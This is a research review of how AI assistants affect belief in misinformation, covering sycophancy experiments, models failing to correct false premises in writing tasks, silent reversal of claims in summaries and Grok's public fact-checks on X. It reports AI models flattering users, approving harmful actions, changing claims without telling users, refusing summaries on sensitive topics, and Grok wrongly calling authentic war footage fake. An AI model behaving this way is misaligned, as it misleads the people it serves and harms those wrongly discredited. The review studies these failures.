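Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI*, tested whether people remain more skeptical after getting help from an AI. They asked 31 people to rate the credibility of nine climate posts on a scale from −5 to +5. The participants rated three posts alone, three with help from ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three alone again. The average rating fell from −1.20 to −2.29 with AI help, and was still −1.98 for the final three posts.

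All nine posts paired a real scientific map with a misleading headline, so participants would have given the same low ratings whether they had become better at spotting misleading posts or just more suspicious of everything. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the increased skepticism as better judgment. They do see a sign of improved reasoning in participants' written explanations, which cited evidence more often, including after participants lost access to the AI. That is encouraging, but people can also cite evidence when they reject a true post. No group rated all nine posts without AI, so practice could explain some of the change.

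### Whether AI help builds lasting skill

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, used both real and fake news so they could distinguish skill at spotting fake news from general suspicion. Their 67 participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four headlines with images, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

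The chatbot had instructions to persuade people of the correct answer, and their accuracy rose by an average of 21 points during the conversations. People who started out wrong changed their minds in 81% of cases, compared with 34% in Berger and colleagues' data. The researchers had beforehand removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an equally persuasive chatbot that was mistaken. Given how often people changed their minds, such a chatbot might persuade them of many wrong answers.

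The improvement did not carry over to new items. After using the chatbot in the final session, people were 15.3 points less accurate on items they judged without help than they had been at the same stage of the first session. Nearly all of this decline was on fake news, which participants had become more likely to accept, whereas Liu and colleagues' results might suggest that they would become too skeptical.

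Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may reduce people's ability to detect misinformation over time, but their evidence is weak. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. If people were losing the skill, this accuracy should have clearly declined too. The larger decline was in accuracy at the end of the 40-minute sessions, when people may have been tired or bored. The experiment also had no group that judged the same items for a month without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of taking the same test repeatedly. The safer conclusion is that the conversations did not teach people to judge new items better.

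The effects of AI conversations can last, however. Rani and colleagues cite earlier work in which talking with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 22%, and the reduction lasted. A person can remember why one claim is false without getting better at judging other claims.

How the chatbot helps may also matter. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be more accurate at the start of sessions, before they had any help, while those whose chatbot gave the answer immediately tended to be less accurate. These are only correlations from an exploratory analysis. The chatbot adapted to what people said, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already reasoning well.

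## Experiments on praise and criticism of users' own views and drafts

In most of the experiments so far, participants judged things other people had written. Someone who shows an assistant their own draft, by contrast, has put effort into it and probably believes it, and may care more about whether it reads well than whether it is true.

Naveed and Fain cite earlier research in which models gave more favorable feedback on a text when the user claimed to have written it. This form of sycophancy arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a more accurate one.

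An assistant can be sycophantic without agreeing with any particular claim. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The assistant contradicts the user but still tells them what they want to hear. Similarly, an assistant could encourage someone to post that the HPV vaccine causes infertility by telling them that it takes courage to speak up, without making the claim itself.

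### Approval of people's actions

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models thousands of prompts in which people asked for advice or described something they had done or planned to do. On average, the models explicitly approved of the user's actions 49% more often than people did.

For general advice questions, people approved in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This could mean a rate of about 58%, if the increase is relative, or about 87%, if it is in percentage points. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also approved of 47% of a set of harmful actions, some of which involved lying or forgery.

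The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. The table shows the differences in ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, between people who got approval and people who got disapproval.

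| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed source (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views about what had happened. Someone who has just written a post may have similarly firm views about it.

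AI approval also affected what people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who got approval, 50% apologized or admitted fault in their messages, compared with 75% of those who got disapproval. This analysis was exploratory, but it is one of the few to find that AI approval changed people's writing rather than their ratings.

People rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A warm tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Telling people that a human wrote the reply made no difference either, although they trusted the supposed human more than the AI.

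These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers left out a neutral reply because people often read neutral replies as approval. The 2025 preprint of the same paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggests that if a user says "I think X. What should I do?" and the assistant offers suggestions without questioning X, it seems to accept X. An assistant that only fixes the grammar of a false post may give the same impression.

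Newer models may flatter users less. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found the least sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and relatively low or moderate levels in Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and GPT 5.4. Models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than workplace conflicts, so results on personal advice may overstate how much an assistant would flatter someone about a post on vaccines.

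### Agreement with people's opinions

Several studies look at opinions and factual beliefs, which are closer to the content of a post. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues, each with more than 1,000 participants. In the first, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to validate the participant's view and another to question it, and gave a third no instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about cats and dogs.

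Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. In Naveed and Fain's experiment on policy topics, the choice of assistant did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions, but the experiment had only 200 participants divided among four assistants.

People saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This could make a chatbot's criticism of a false post less effective, because a user who thinks the chatbot is biased has a reason to ignore the criticism.

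In the third experiment, the researchers tested the effects of validation and information separately. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on people's attitudes, while validation mostly affected how much they enjoyed the conversation. An assistant that supplies arguments for a false post might therefore strengthen the user's belief more than one that only praises it.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) found a similar pattern in a task with a correct answer. The researchers told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, but not what the rule was (all three numbers must be even). In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and got another example from a GPT-5.1 chatbot. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples, all of which were supposed to follow the true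 rule.

| Chatbot's examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the ordinary chatbot (bottom row) became slightly more confident, although few of them found the rule. The random examples made people much less confident because they often showed that a guess was wrong. Another version of the chatbot had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically, but none on how to choose examples. With this version, 11.8% found the rule, so the ordinary chatbot's poor result was probably due more to its examples than to flattery.

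Batista and Griffiths explain the rise in confidence with Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every example is three different even numbers from 2 to 20, in ascending order. There are 120 such sequences, and in 8 of them the numbers go up by two. A user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two", and guesses the second. The chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits the guess.

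The chatbot chose 8-10-12 to fit the user's guess. If the user assumes that it picked at random from all the sequences that follow the rule, the example had a 1 in 8 chance of coming up under the narrow rule and a 1 in 120 chance under the broad one. That makes it 15 times as likely under the narrow rule, so the user's confidence in that rule should rise from 50% to 94%. This reasoning is sound, but it rests on a false assumption. A random example from the broad rule would have ruled out the narrow rule 112 times out of 120.

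The general result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a possible rule, d₀ is what the user knew before talking to the chatbot, and d₁ is the chatbot's example. E is the average over many users, who guess each rule with the probability they assign to it. The equation means that the chatbot's examples do not, on average, move users closer to the truth, although individual users become more confident in whatever they guessed. In the worked example, users who guess the narrow rule become 94% sure of it, most who guess the broad rule can eliminate the narrow one, and average belief in the narrow rule stays at 50%.

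This was an abstract game with nothing at stake, and people may respond differently when they care about the answer. The fall in confidence among people shown random examples is also somewhat uncertain, because 16.1% of them gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those shown examples that fitted their guesses.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the user's opinion and can make evidence up. The user starts out undecided and updates by Bayes'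 rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds of one answer by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), so a user who hears 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one is more than 99% sure of the false answer. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became this sure of the false answer. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, but about half did when every reply was sycophantic, because the chatbot reinforced whichever answer the user happened to start with. The rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

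Limiting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. If the user states the false opinion, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a piece picked at random. A sycophantic assistant helping with the vaccine post could likewise mislead the user without stating anything false, by mentioning only real cases of side effects.

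Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. They were misled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the pattern became easier to notice, and users were misled less often. These results describe an idealized reasoner in a long conversation, while someone checking a post might send only one or two messages.

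These studies measured willingness to apologize, strength of opinion, confidence in a rule and simulated belief, but not whether people shared misinformation. Belief can rise much more than willingness to post, as Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories showed.

### Feedback on drafts

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned praise or criticism to drafts containing a false claim and then measured whether people posted them. The closest experiments measured revisions, or posting in settings where truth was not at issue.

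In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop about receiving the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbors. They had to get feedback at least twice from one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini before submitting a final draft. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. None of the versions was allowed to rewrite the email.

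People added more to their emails after feedback from the blunter, accuracy-focused assistant than after feedback from the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly. Everyone had to submit an email, so the experiment can't show whether criticism would have made some people give up. The emails also contained no false factual claims for the assistants to correct.

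The four versions differed much more when the researchers asked them factual questions and repeatedly challenged their answers. Under this pressure, the accuracy-focused version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. An ordinary assistant might therefore object to a false claim in a draft at first but accept it if the user insists.

Møller and colleagues came closer to measuring posting. About three-quarters of the people who could get AI feedback on their draft comments used it at least once. How they revised their comments depended on the topic. When discussing whether cats or dogs are better, they made no changes in 41.7% of cases. On the health benefits of oats, they more often restructured the comment (18.8%) or updated its information (17.8%). On universal basic income, they most often changed the argument (17.3%).

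This suggests that people take feedback more seriously when credibility matters, which is encouraging for posts about health. However, the tool suggested changes such as clarifying an argument, adding a personal anecdote or keeping a balanced tone. Someone who believed a false claim about oats could have followed this advice and made their false comment more persuasive.

People posted the comment in over 89% of these cases, but the researchers do not report how often people without the tool posted the comments they started. Without that comparison, the figure does not show whether feedback made people more or less likely to post.

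In the same experiment, another group could chat freely with an AI while taking part in the discussion. Of their messages, 24.1% tried to check facts and 13.0% asked for help writing a reply. In the discussion about oats, 40.4% were fact checks. People may check facts quite often when the topic is factual and a chat window is open beside the discussion, but a button labeled "AI Feedback" may give them less reason to do so.

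People also often accept bad advice about their own writing. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), university students wrote a short proposal for analyzing data, then received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students adopted 65% of the flawed suggestions. Students who had to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each suggestion adopted 41% of the flawed ones, and no fewer of the sound ones.

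Requiring an explanation therefore made students more selective, much as people were more selective when clicking the share button meant vouching for a headline's accuracy. But the main comparison involved only 129 students, who were doing a class exercise and had less reason to protect the draft than someone writing a post about a cause they care about. Many of their explanations were also superficial. The result suggests that an assistant can add false content to a draft that had none, a risk that is easy to miss when the concern is whether it approves of what the user has already written.

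### A field trial of criticism before posting

The best evidence that criticism of a draft can change what people post comes from a trial without AI. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2025) tested a Reddit feature that checks a post against a community's rules while the user is writing it. Moderators write the rules as text patterns. For example, a community for questions can require titles to end with a question mark. If the draft breaks a rule, the user sees a message, and the software may block the post until they fix it.

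Over 63 days, the researchers randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 communities to have the feature or not.

| Outcome | Change with Post Guidance |
|---|---|
| Posts started | −5.7% |
| Posts submitted | −13% |
| Posts still up after 72 hours | +5.8% |
| Posts removed automatically | −34.9% |
| Posts removed by human moderators | +2.7% (not significant) |

People submitted fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up. If people submitted 100 posts without the feature and moderators removed half, 50 would stay up. With the feature, people would submit 87, and about 53 would stay up, more than before because some people fixed their drafts. A good assistant would likewise stop some posts that contain errors, correct others and leave sound posts alone.

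However, checking facts is harder than checking for a question mark. Most of these rules told users exactly what to change, whereas someone who posts that vaccines cause infertility would have to abandon the post's point to correct it. Removals by human moderators, who handle problems that simple patterns miss, did not fall. Some of the drop in submissions may also have come from fewer people needing to resubmit after a removal.

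Posts written with the feature got 28.6% more comments and 36.1% more upvotes. If better drafts attract more attention, an assistant that improves the form of a false post could spread it further, even if the user would have posted it without help. The trial did not test this, because the rules weren't about truth.

*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote notes on whether a social media post was misleading, received AI feedback, then revised their notes and could change their verdict on the post. The researchers told some participants that the feedback came from a human expert, so the design could separate the effect of the feedback from that of its supposed source. To study sharing, researchers could instead have people write posts based on true or false claims, then give them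 praise, criticism, comments on style alone or no feedback.

*CrossWeave* (Fang, Hirave and colleagues, 2026) presents a working demonstration that could be adapted for an experiment on praise and criticism of users' drafts. As a user drafts a reply, the system shows AI feedback that acknowledges the draft's strengths and suggests improvements, along with three simulated reactions from different kinds of readers. It also disables the submit button for several seconds. The researchers have not yet reported how this affects what users post.

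### When AI rewrites a post

Many users ask AI to improve a draft rather than comment on it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rewrites keep the user's opinion. They asked nine models to improve human-written posts on contested topics such as abortion, feminism and climate change, with instructions to preserve the author's voice and meaning. Software then scored the stance of each original and rewrite from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

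The rewrites shifted the opinions expressed in posts in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them toward "against". Other models showed broadly similar patterns. The shifts appeared even though the researchers counted only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, since few people would post a text that contradicted them. Clearer writing can't fully explain the shifts, because it should make posts on both sides easier to classify and move them away from the middle in both directions.

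Tsirtsis and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalizing education. The assistant drops the hedge and returns a post urging readers to embrace AI's potential for every student. If an assistant did the same to "I've heard the HPV vaccine might affect fertility", it would turn a doubtful claim into a confident false one. This is an inference, because the experiment measured opinions rather than factual claims.

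Small shifts could add up as people read one another's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with the equation

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at time t, between 0 and 1, and λᵢ is how strongly they hold to their original opinion. Wᵢⱼ is how much person j influences them, and f is the change the AI makes to an opinion before others see it.

Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5 and gives that original opinion a weight of 0.2, and the AI's rewrites move every posted opinion a tenth of the way toward 1. The first rewrite turns 0.5 into 0.55. As people respond to each other's rewritten posts, their opinions settle at about 0.64, so an initial shift of 0.05 in posts becomes a shift of 0.14 in what people believe. This example assumes that everyone uses the AI and is easily influenced by what they read. If they gave their original opinions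 a weight of 0.8, their opinions would settle at about 0.51.

A developer's instructions can also affect which views its AI supports. X has published how it implements "Explain this post", a feature in which Grok adds context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature and found that Grok's context on posts about abortion supported pro-life authors' positions more often than pro-choice authors' positions. They traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions. The feature comments on published posts, but instructions for feedback on drafts could have similar unintended effects.

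### Whether assistants correct false claims in writing tasks

Approval by silence is a problem only if assistants fail to mention false claims when someone asks for help with a text. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 false premises, such as that Tesla launched the Model S in 2008 (it was 2012). Eight models received each premise first in a plain question and then in a writing task. In the task, the user might be writing a literature review, with a set format and length and an instruction discouraging extra comments.

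The table shows results for five of the models. The first two columns give the percentage of premises that the model treated as fact without caveat. The last column covers only the premises that the model corrected when asked a plain question, and shows how many of these it then accepted in at least one of up to 10 versions of the task.

| Model | Plain question | Writing task | Accepted in at least one version |
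|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 60.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0% | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 30.0% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 31.0% |

The last column overstates the problem for a typical request, because one failure in 10 attempts is enough to count. The middle column is a better guide, and it still shows that most of these models failed to correct many errors they would have corrected if asked directly. The models also differ widely, so the choice of assistant could matter a great deal.

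The wording of the request had a strong effect. With a 50-word limit and no other instructions, four of the models accepted 10% to 26% of the false premises. When the user also claimed to know the topic and said there was "no need to verify the basics", they accepted 36% to 84%. Saying only that the text was for a thesis or a presentation made almost no difference.

Chen and colleagues also examined the internal workings of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its internal representation of a false claim was almost identical whether or not it went on to correct the claim, which suggests that its failures to correct claims came from how it selected a response and not from missing knowledge. When they adjusted the model's internal activity while it wrote, it corrected 58.2% of the false claims it had previously let through. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the problem without teaching the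 model new facts.

The models in these tests had to write new text based on a false premise. Asking an assistant to polish a finished post is a narrower request, and might lead to even fewer corrections because the assistant doesn't need to use the facts. But a well-known falsehood about vaccines that is the main point of a post should be easier to notice than a wrong date in a question about cars. A direct test would ask assistants to polish finished posts and count how often they point out that the claims are false. The researchers ran these tests between January and March 2026, so the models are also no longer the newest.

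An assistant that corrects a false claim may still help with the rest of the request. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), a test on 100 health questions that contained false assumptions, GPT-5 addressed at least one false assumption in 88% of the questions, but in 73% it also gave information that accepted one. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 78% and 60%. An assistant could similarly tell a user that a vaccine claim in their draft post is false and then return a polished version of the post. It is unknown whether the user would publish it.

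Some models make the opposite mistake and change a claim without telling the user. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize pairs of documents that differed only in a central claim. For most topics, the claim was true in one document and false in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it added a separate note that the claim was false. Every model was less faithful to claims that conflicted with what it had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized such claims faithfully 66.7% of the time, 32.3 percentage points less often than claims that matched what it had learned.

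The models failed in different ways. On documents about sensitive topics such as health misinformation, Claude often refused to write the summary, which the user would at least notice. In 46.9% of cases, one version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim without flagging the change. If an assistant reversed the claim in the vaccine post, the user might publish a true statement by accident, or notice the change and stop trusting the assistant.

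Silent changes are more harmful when the user is right and the assistant is wrong. When the researchers asked Claude to reason before summarizing, it faithfully summarized only 42.4% of the claims it should have agreed with, often because it treated correct but surprising statements as fiction or satire. A user with a surprising but true post could get back a weaker version and would need to compare the two drafts to see what had changed.

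## AI fact-checks in real use

Most conversations with AI assistants are private, but people on X often ask AI bots to check posts in public. A user replies to a post, tags Grok or Perplexity and asks a question like "is this true?", and the bot answers underneath. The news site Indicator reports that such questions were the most common messages to Grok in its first six months on X, starting in March 2025. These exchanges leave a public record of which posts people question and how the bots answer.

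### Requests and verdicts

Renault and colleagues count 1,555,275 English-language requests to the two bots between February and September 2025 in the latest version of their study, which *Fact-check?* summarizes. The count was 1,671,841 in an earlier version, where fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

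When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false. The rest were milder disagreements.

The latest version also compares Grok-3 with three professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. These rates make Grok-3 look about as good as a professional, but the disagreement among fact-checkers also shows that many of the posts had no obvious right answer. The earlier version used 100 posts, and its results were less favorable to Grok. The Grok bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

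The bots' verdicts mostly matched Community Notes, the corrections that X users write for misleading posts. But Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts labeled misleading in the notes. If the notes were right, the bots endorsed misleading content in each of these cases.

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Seeing the bots' fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies, but responses split along party lines when people knew that a fact-check came from Grok. These results don't show whether the fact-checks affected what people shared.

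Checking a claim with a second chatbot helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, NewsGuard found that Grok and Perplexity both confirmed a false claim that China had sent military aid to Iran by cargo plane. A chatbot's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. The Quint, an Indian news outlet, describes a thread in which both chatbots approved a claim based on a survey of two Indian states, but Perplexity gave a different answer when another user reworded the question.

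### Who sees the answers

For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March 7 to May 28, 2025. About half of the prompts were in English. People asked for information in 36.6% of cases, tried to verify something in 17.8% and joked in 9.9%.

The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so most verdicts can influence sharing only by the person who asked and a few dozen others. The exceptions could still matter a lot, because an answer under a viral post can reach many more people, and users also share screenshots of answers.

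In the sample, 76.8% of users had prompted Grok only once, which the researchers describe as shallow adoption. But they sampled replies rather than following users over time, so someone who asked Grok ten questions could easily appear only once.

Grok's main advantage over human fact-checkers is speed. The median reply came 2.7 minutes after the request, and by early 2026 this had fallen to 59 seconds. The median displayed note appeared 21 hours after the original post. Of the posts that eventually got a displayed note, 85.7% had been the subject of a question to Grok first. Only 4.9% of the 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about attracted any note, displayed or not.

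Some X users tag Grok to correct other people. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 made through Grok. Within a day, 72% of the self-written corrections had drawn at least one personal attack, compared with none of the Grok corrections. People may correct others more often if they can do so without being insulted. But the Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, and a question provokes less anger than a flat contradiction, so the difference may not be due only to Grok.

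### Why other systems rarely say "true"

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren sampled 10% of the requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true". After they removed deleted posts and replies, the sample covered 29,294 posts. Grok gave a definite verdict on 19,042 of them and rated 51.4% of these true. People therefore questioned posts that Grok rated accurate about as often as posts it rated inaccurate.

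The table shows how often each system's verdicts are positive.

| Source of the verdicts | Share that are "true" or "not misleading" |
|---|---|
| Grok, on posts people asked about | 51.4% |
| Notes that contributors wrote on the same posts | 27.3% |
| Displayed notes on the same posts | 0% |
| Professional fact-checkers (39 organizations) | 8.0% |

Professional fact-checkers choose which claims to check, and they mostly publish verdicts on false ones. By contrast, 73.7% of the verdicts from Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, are "true". The low share of "true" verdicts at other organizations therefore seems to reflect their choice of claims more than any reluctance to call something true.

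The zero for displayed notes is a result of X's rules. Contributors rate one another's notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The scoring algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is in general. The algorithm works out a scale of opinion from the ratings, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on that scale. If only people on one side like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings and i_n stays low, so the note doesn't appear.

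A note saying that a post is accurate can't appear however high it scores, because the code selects only from notes that call a post misleading. X stopped scoring accuracy notes in March 2022, saying that raters often thought the posts didn't need a note. It has since resumed scoring them and says in its documentation that it plans to make them eligible to appear. Contributors wrote 2,981 accuracy notes on the posts in this sample. Raters marked them helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

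Grok is therefore one of the few places where someone who doubts a true post can get confirmation. This could reduce overcorrection, since people sometimes don't share true posts they are unsure about. But when Grok wrongly calls a post true, there is often no human verdict to contradict it. Of the posts that Grok judged true, 89.6% had no note of any kind.

All these findings depend on Grok's verdicts. To check them, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model judge a sample of the posts. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is reassuring, but the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

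Grok's verdicts can also be checked against the notes. Notes calling a post misleading appeared on 1.6% of the posts that Grok judged true and 7.0% of those it judged false. These figures imply that Grok judged true about a fifth of the posts that had both a displayed note and a definite verdict, close to the 21% to 28% from 2025. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true were about framing, missing context or minor details rather than the main claim.

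### Community Notes after Grok's launch

Community Notes activity fell after Grok arrived. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before the launch to project what would have happened without Grok. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of notes, ratings, contributors and requests for notes were all significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues observed a substantial drop in proposed notes too. They speculate that AI may be replacing notes rather than complementing them, but say their data do not show a causal effect.

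I don't think the projection shows one either. It counts every change in those months as an effect of Grok, and three months is a short time to project a trend from. A US presidential inauguration also fell in those months and may have given contributors more to argue about than usual.

Community Notes already had other problems. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports that the numbers of ratings and active contributors on X had been roughly flat for the two years to November 2025. This suggests that Grok did not cause a large and lasting fall. In October 2025, Indicator described signs of fatigue among contributors, who see about 90% of their notes go unpublished. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that little is known about what keeps contributors engaged, which makes changes in participation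 hard to explain.

Bobek and colleagues found that, after adjusting for factors such as popularity, posts with more requests to Grok were no more or less likely to receive requests for Community Notes or to have a note displayed. If people were asking Grok instead of requesting notes, we might expect fewer note requests on these posts. But comparing posts would miss contributors who had stopped using Community Notes altogether. Grok may well have replaced some notes, but we can't tell how many without a comparison group that didn't get Grok.

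### What a displayed note does to sharing

If Grok is replacing notes, it matters how well notes work. Researchers have estimated this by comparing each post that got a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that didn't, chosen so that the two spread at the same rate before the note appeared. The best estimate is that a note reduces reposts by about 46% after it appears, but by only slightly more than 10% over the post's whole life.

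The second figure is much smaller because notes arrive late. For example, if three-quarters of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46% prevents only about 12% of the total. A verdict shown on the post within a minute could in principle prevent far more.

Grok's verdicts arrive that quickly, but they appear in replies rather than on the post itself, so most people who see the post never see them. A note is visible to everyone who is about to repost, so the 46% is no guide to the effect of Grok's replies. Notes also seem to affect the post itself more than what its author posts later. The title of one recent study states its finding, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

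X has also let AI write Community Notes since September 2025. Indicator reports that by January 2026, AI systems were writing about 18% of the notes that raters found helpful. The first AI note writer to be field-tested can examine text, images and video, and it searches the web and X before drafting a note, according to a summary reproduced by Human Progress. Human contributors then rate the note, a check that Grok's replies don't get.

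R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* evaluates seven months of AI-written notes. These notes needed 304 ratings per successful note, compared with 908 for human notes. Raters praised their directness, sourcing and neutral tone, and most often criticized them as unnecessary. But they took about as long to get a verdict, with a median of 6.0 hours compared with 6.3 for human notes, presumably because both have to wait for human raters. AI writers can increase the number of notes, but notes won't appear much sooner unless rating also gets faster.

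### Two errors in wartime

On February 28, 2026, the first day of a US and Israeli attack on Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing at least 160 people, most of them children. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) traces Grok's answers to people who asked about a video of the aftermath, which DW confirmed was authentic footage from Minab. Grok told one user that the video showed a 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. When pressed for proof, it linked to an old news report with different footage. It then replied that the clips matched and added, "No US-Israel strike on an Iranian school." Grok told other users that the video showed a 2021 attack in Kabul, and later gave some the correct answer.

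Some people used these answers against the news organizations that had reported the strike correctly. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes users relying on Grok to claim that the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets had published a fake image. Grok kept giving the wrong answer for hours and called the media reports a hoax. When journalists at the Spanish news agency EFE complained about Grok's verdict on a video they had published, they received a lot of abuse. Ara's *Iranian citizens protest in Tehran against the bombings* (2026) reports that Grok's eventual correction did not go viral and the wrong verdict kept circulating.

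Grok also gave correct answers about Minab. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, 147 times on the first day of the war and 560 times by April 8. Factnameh had traced key footage to the school within hours, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. But two people asking about the same video at about the same time could get opposite answers. ASL19 counted mentions but not errors, so these counts don't show how often Grok was right.

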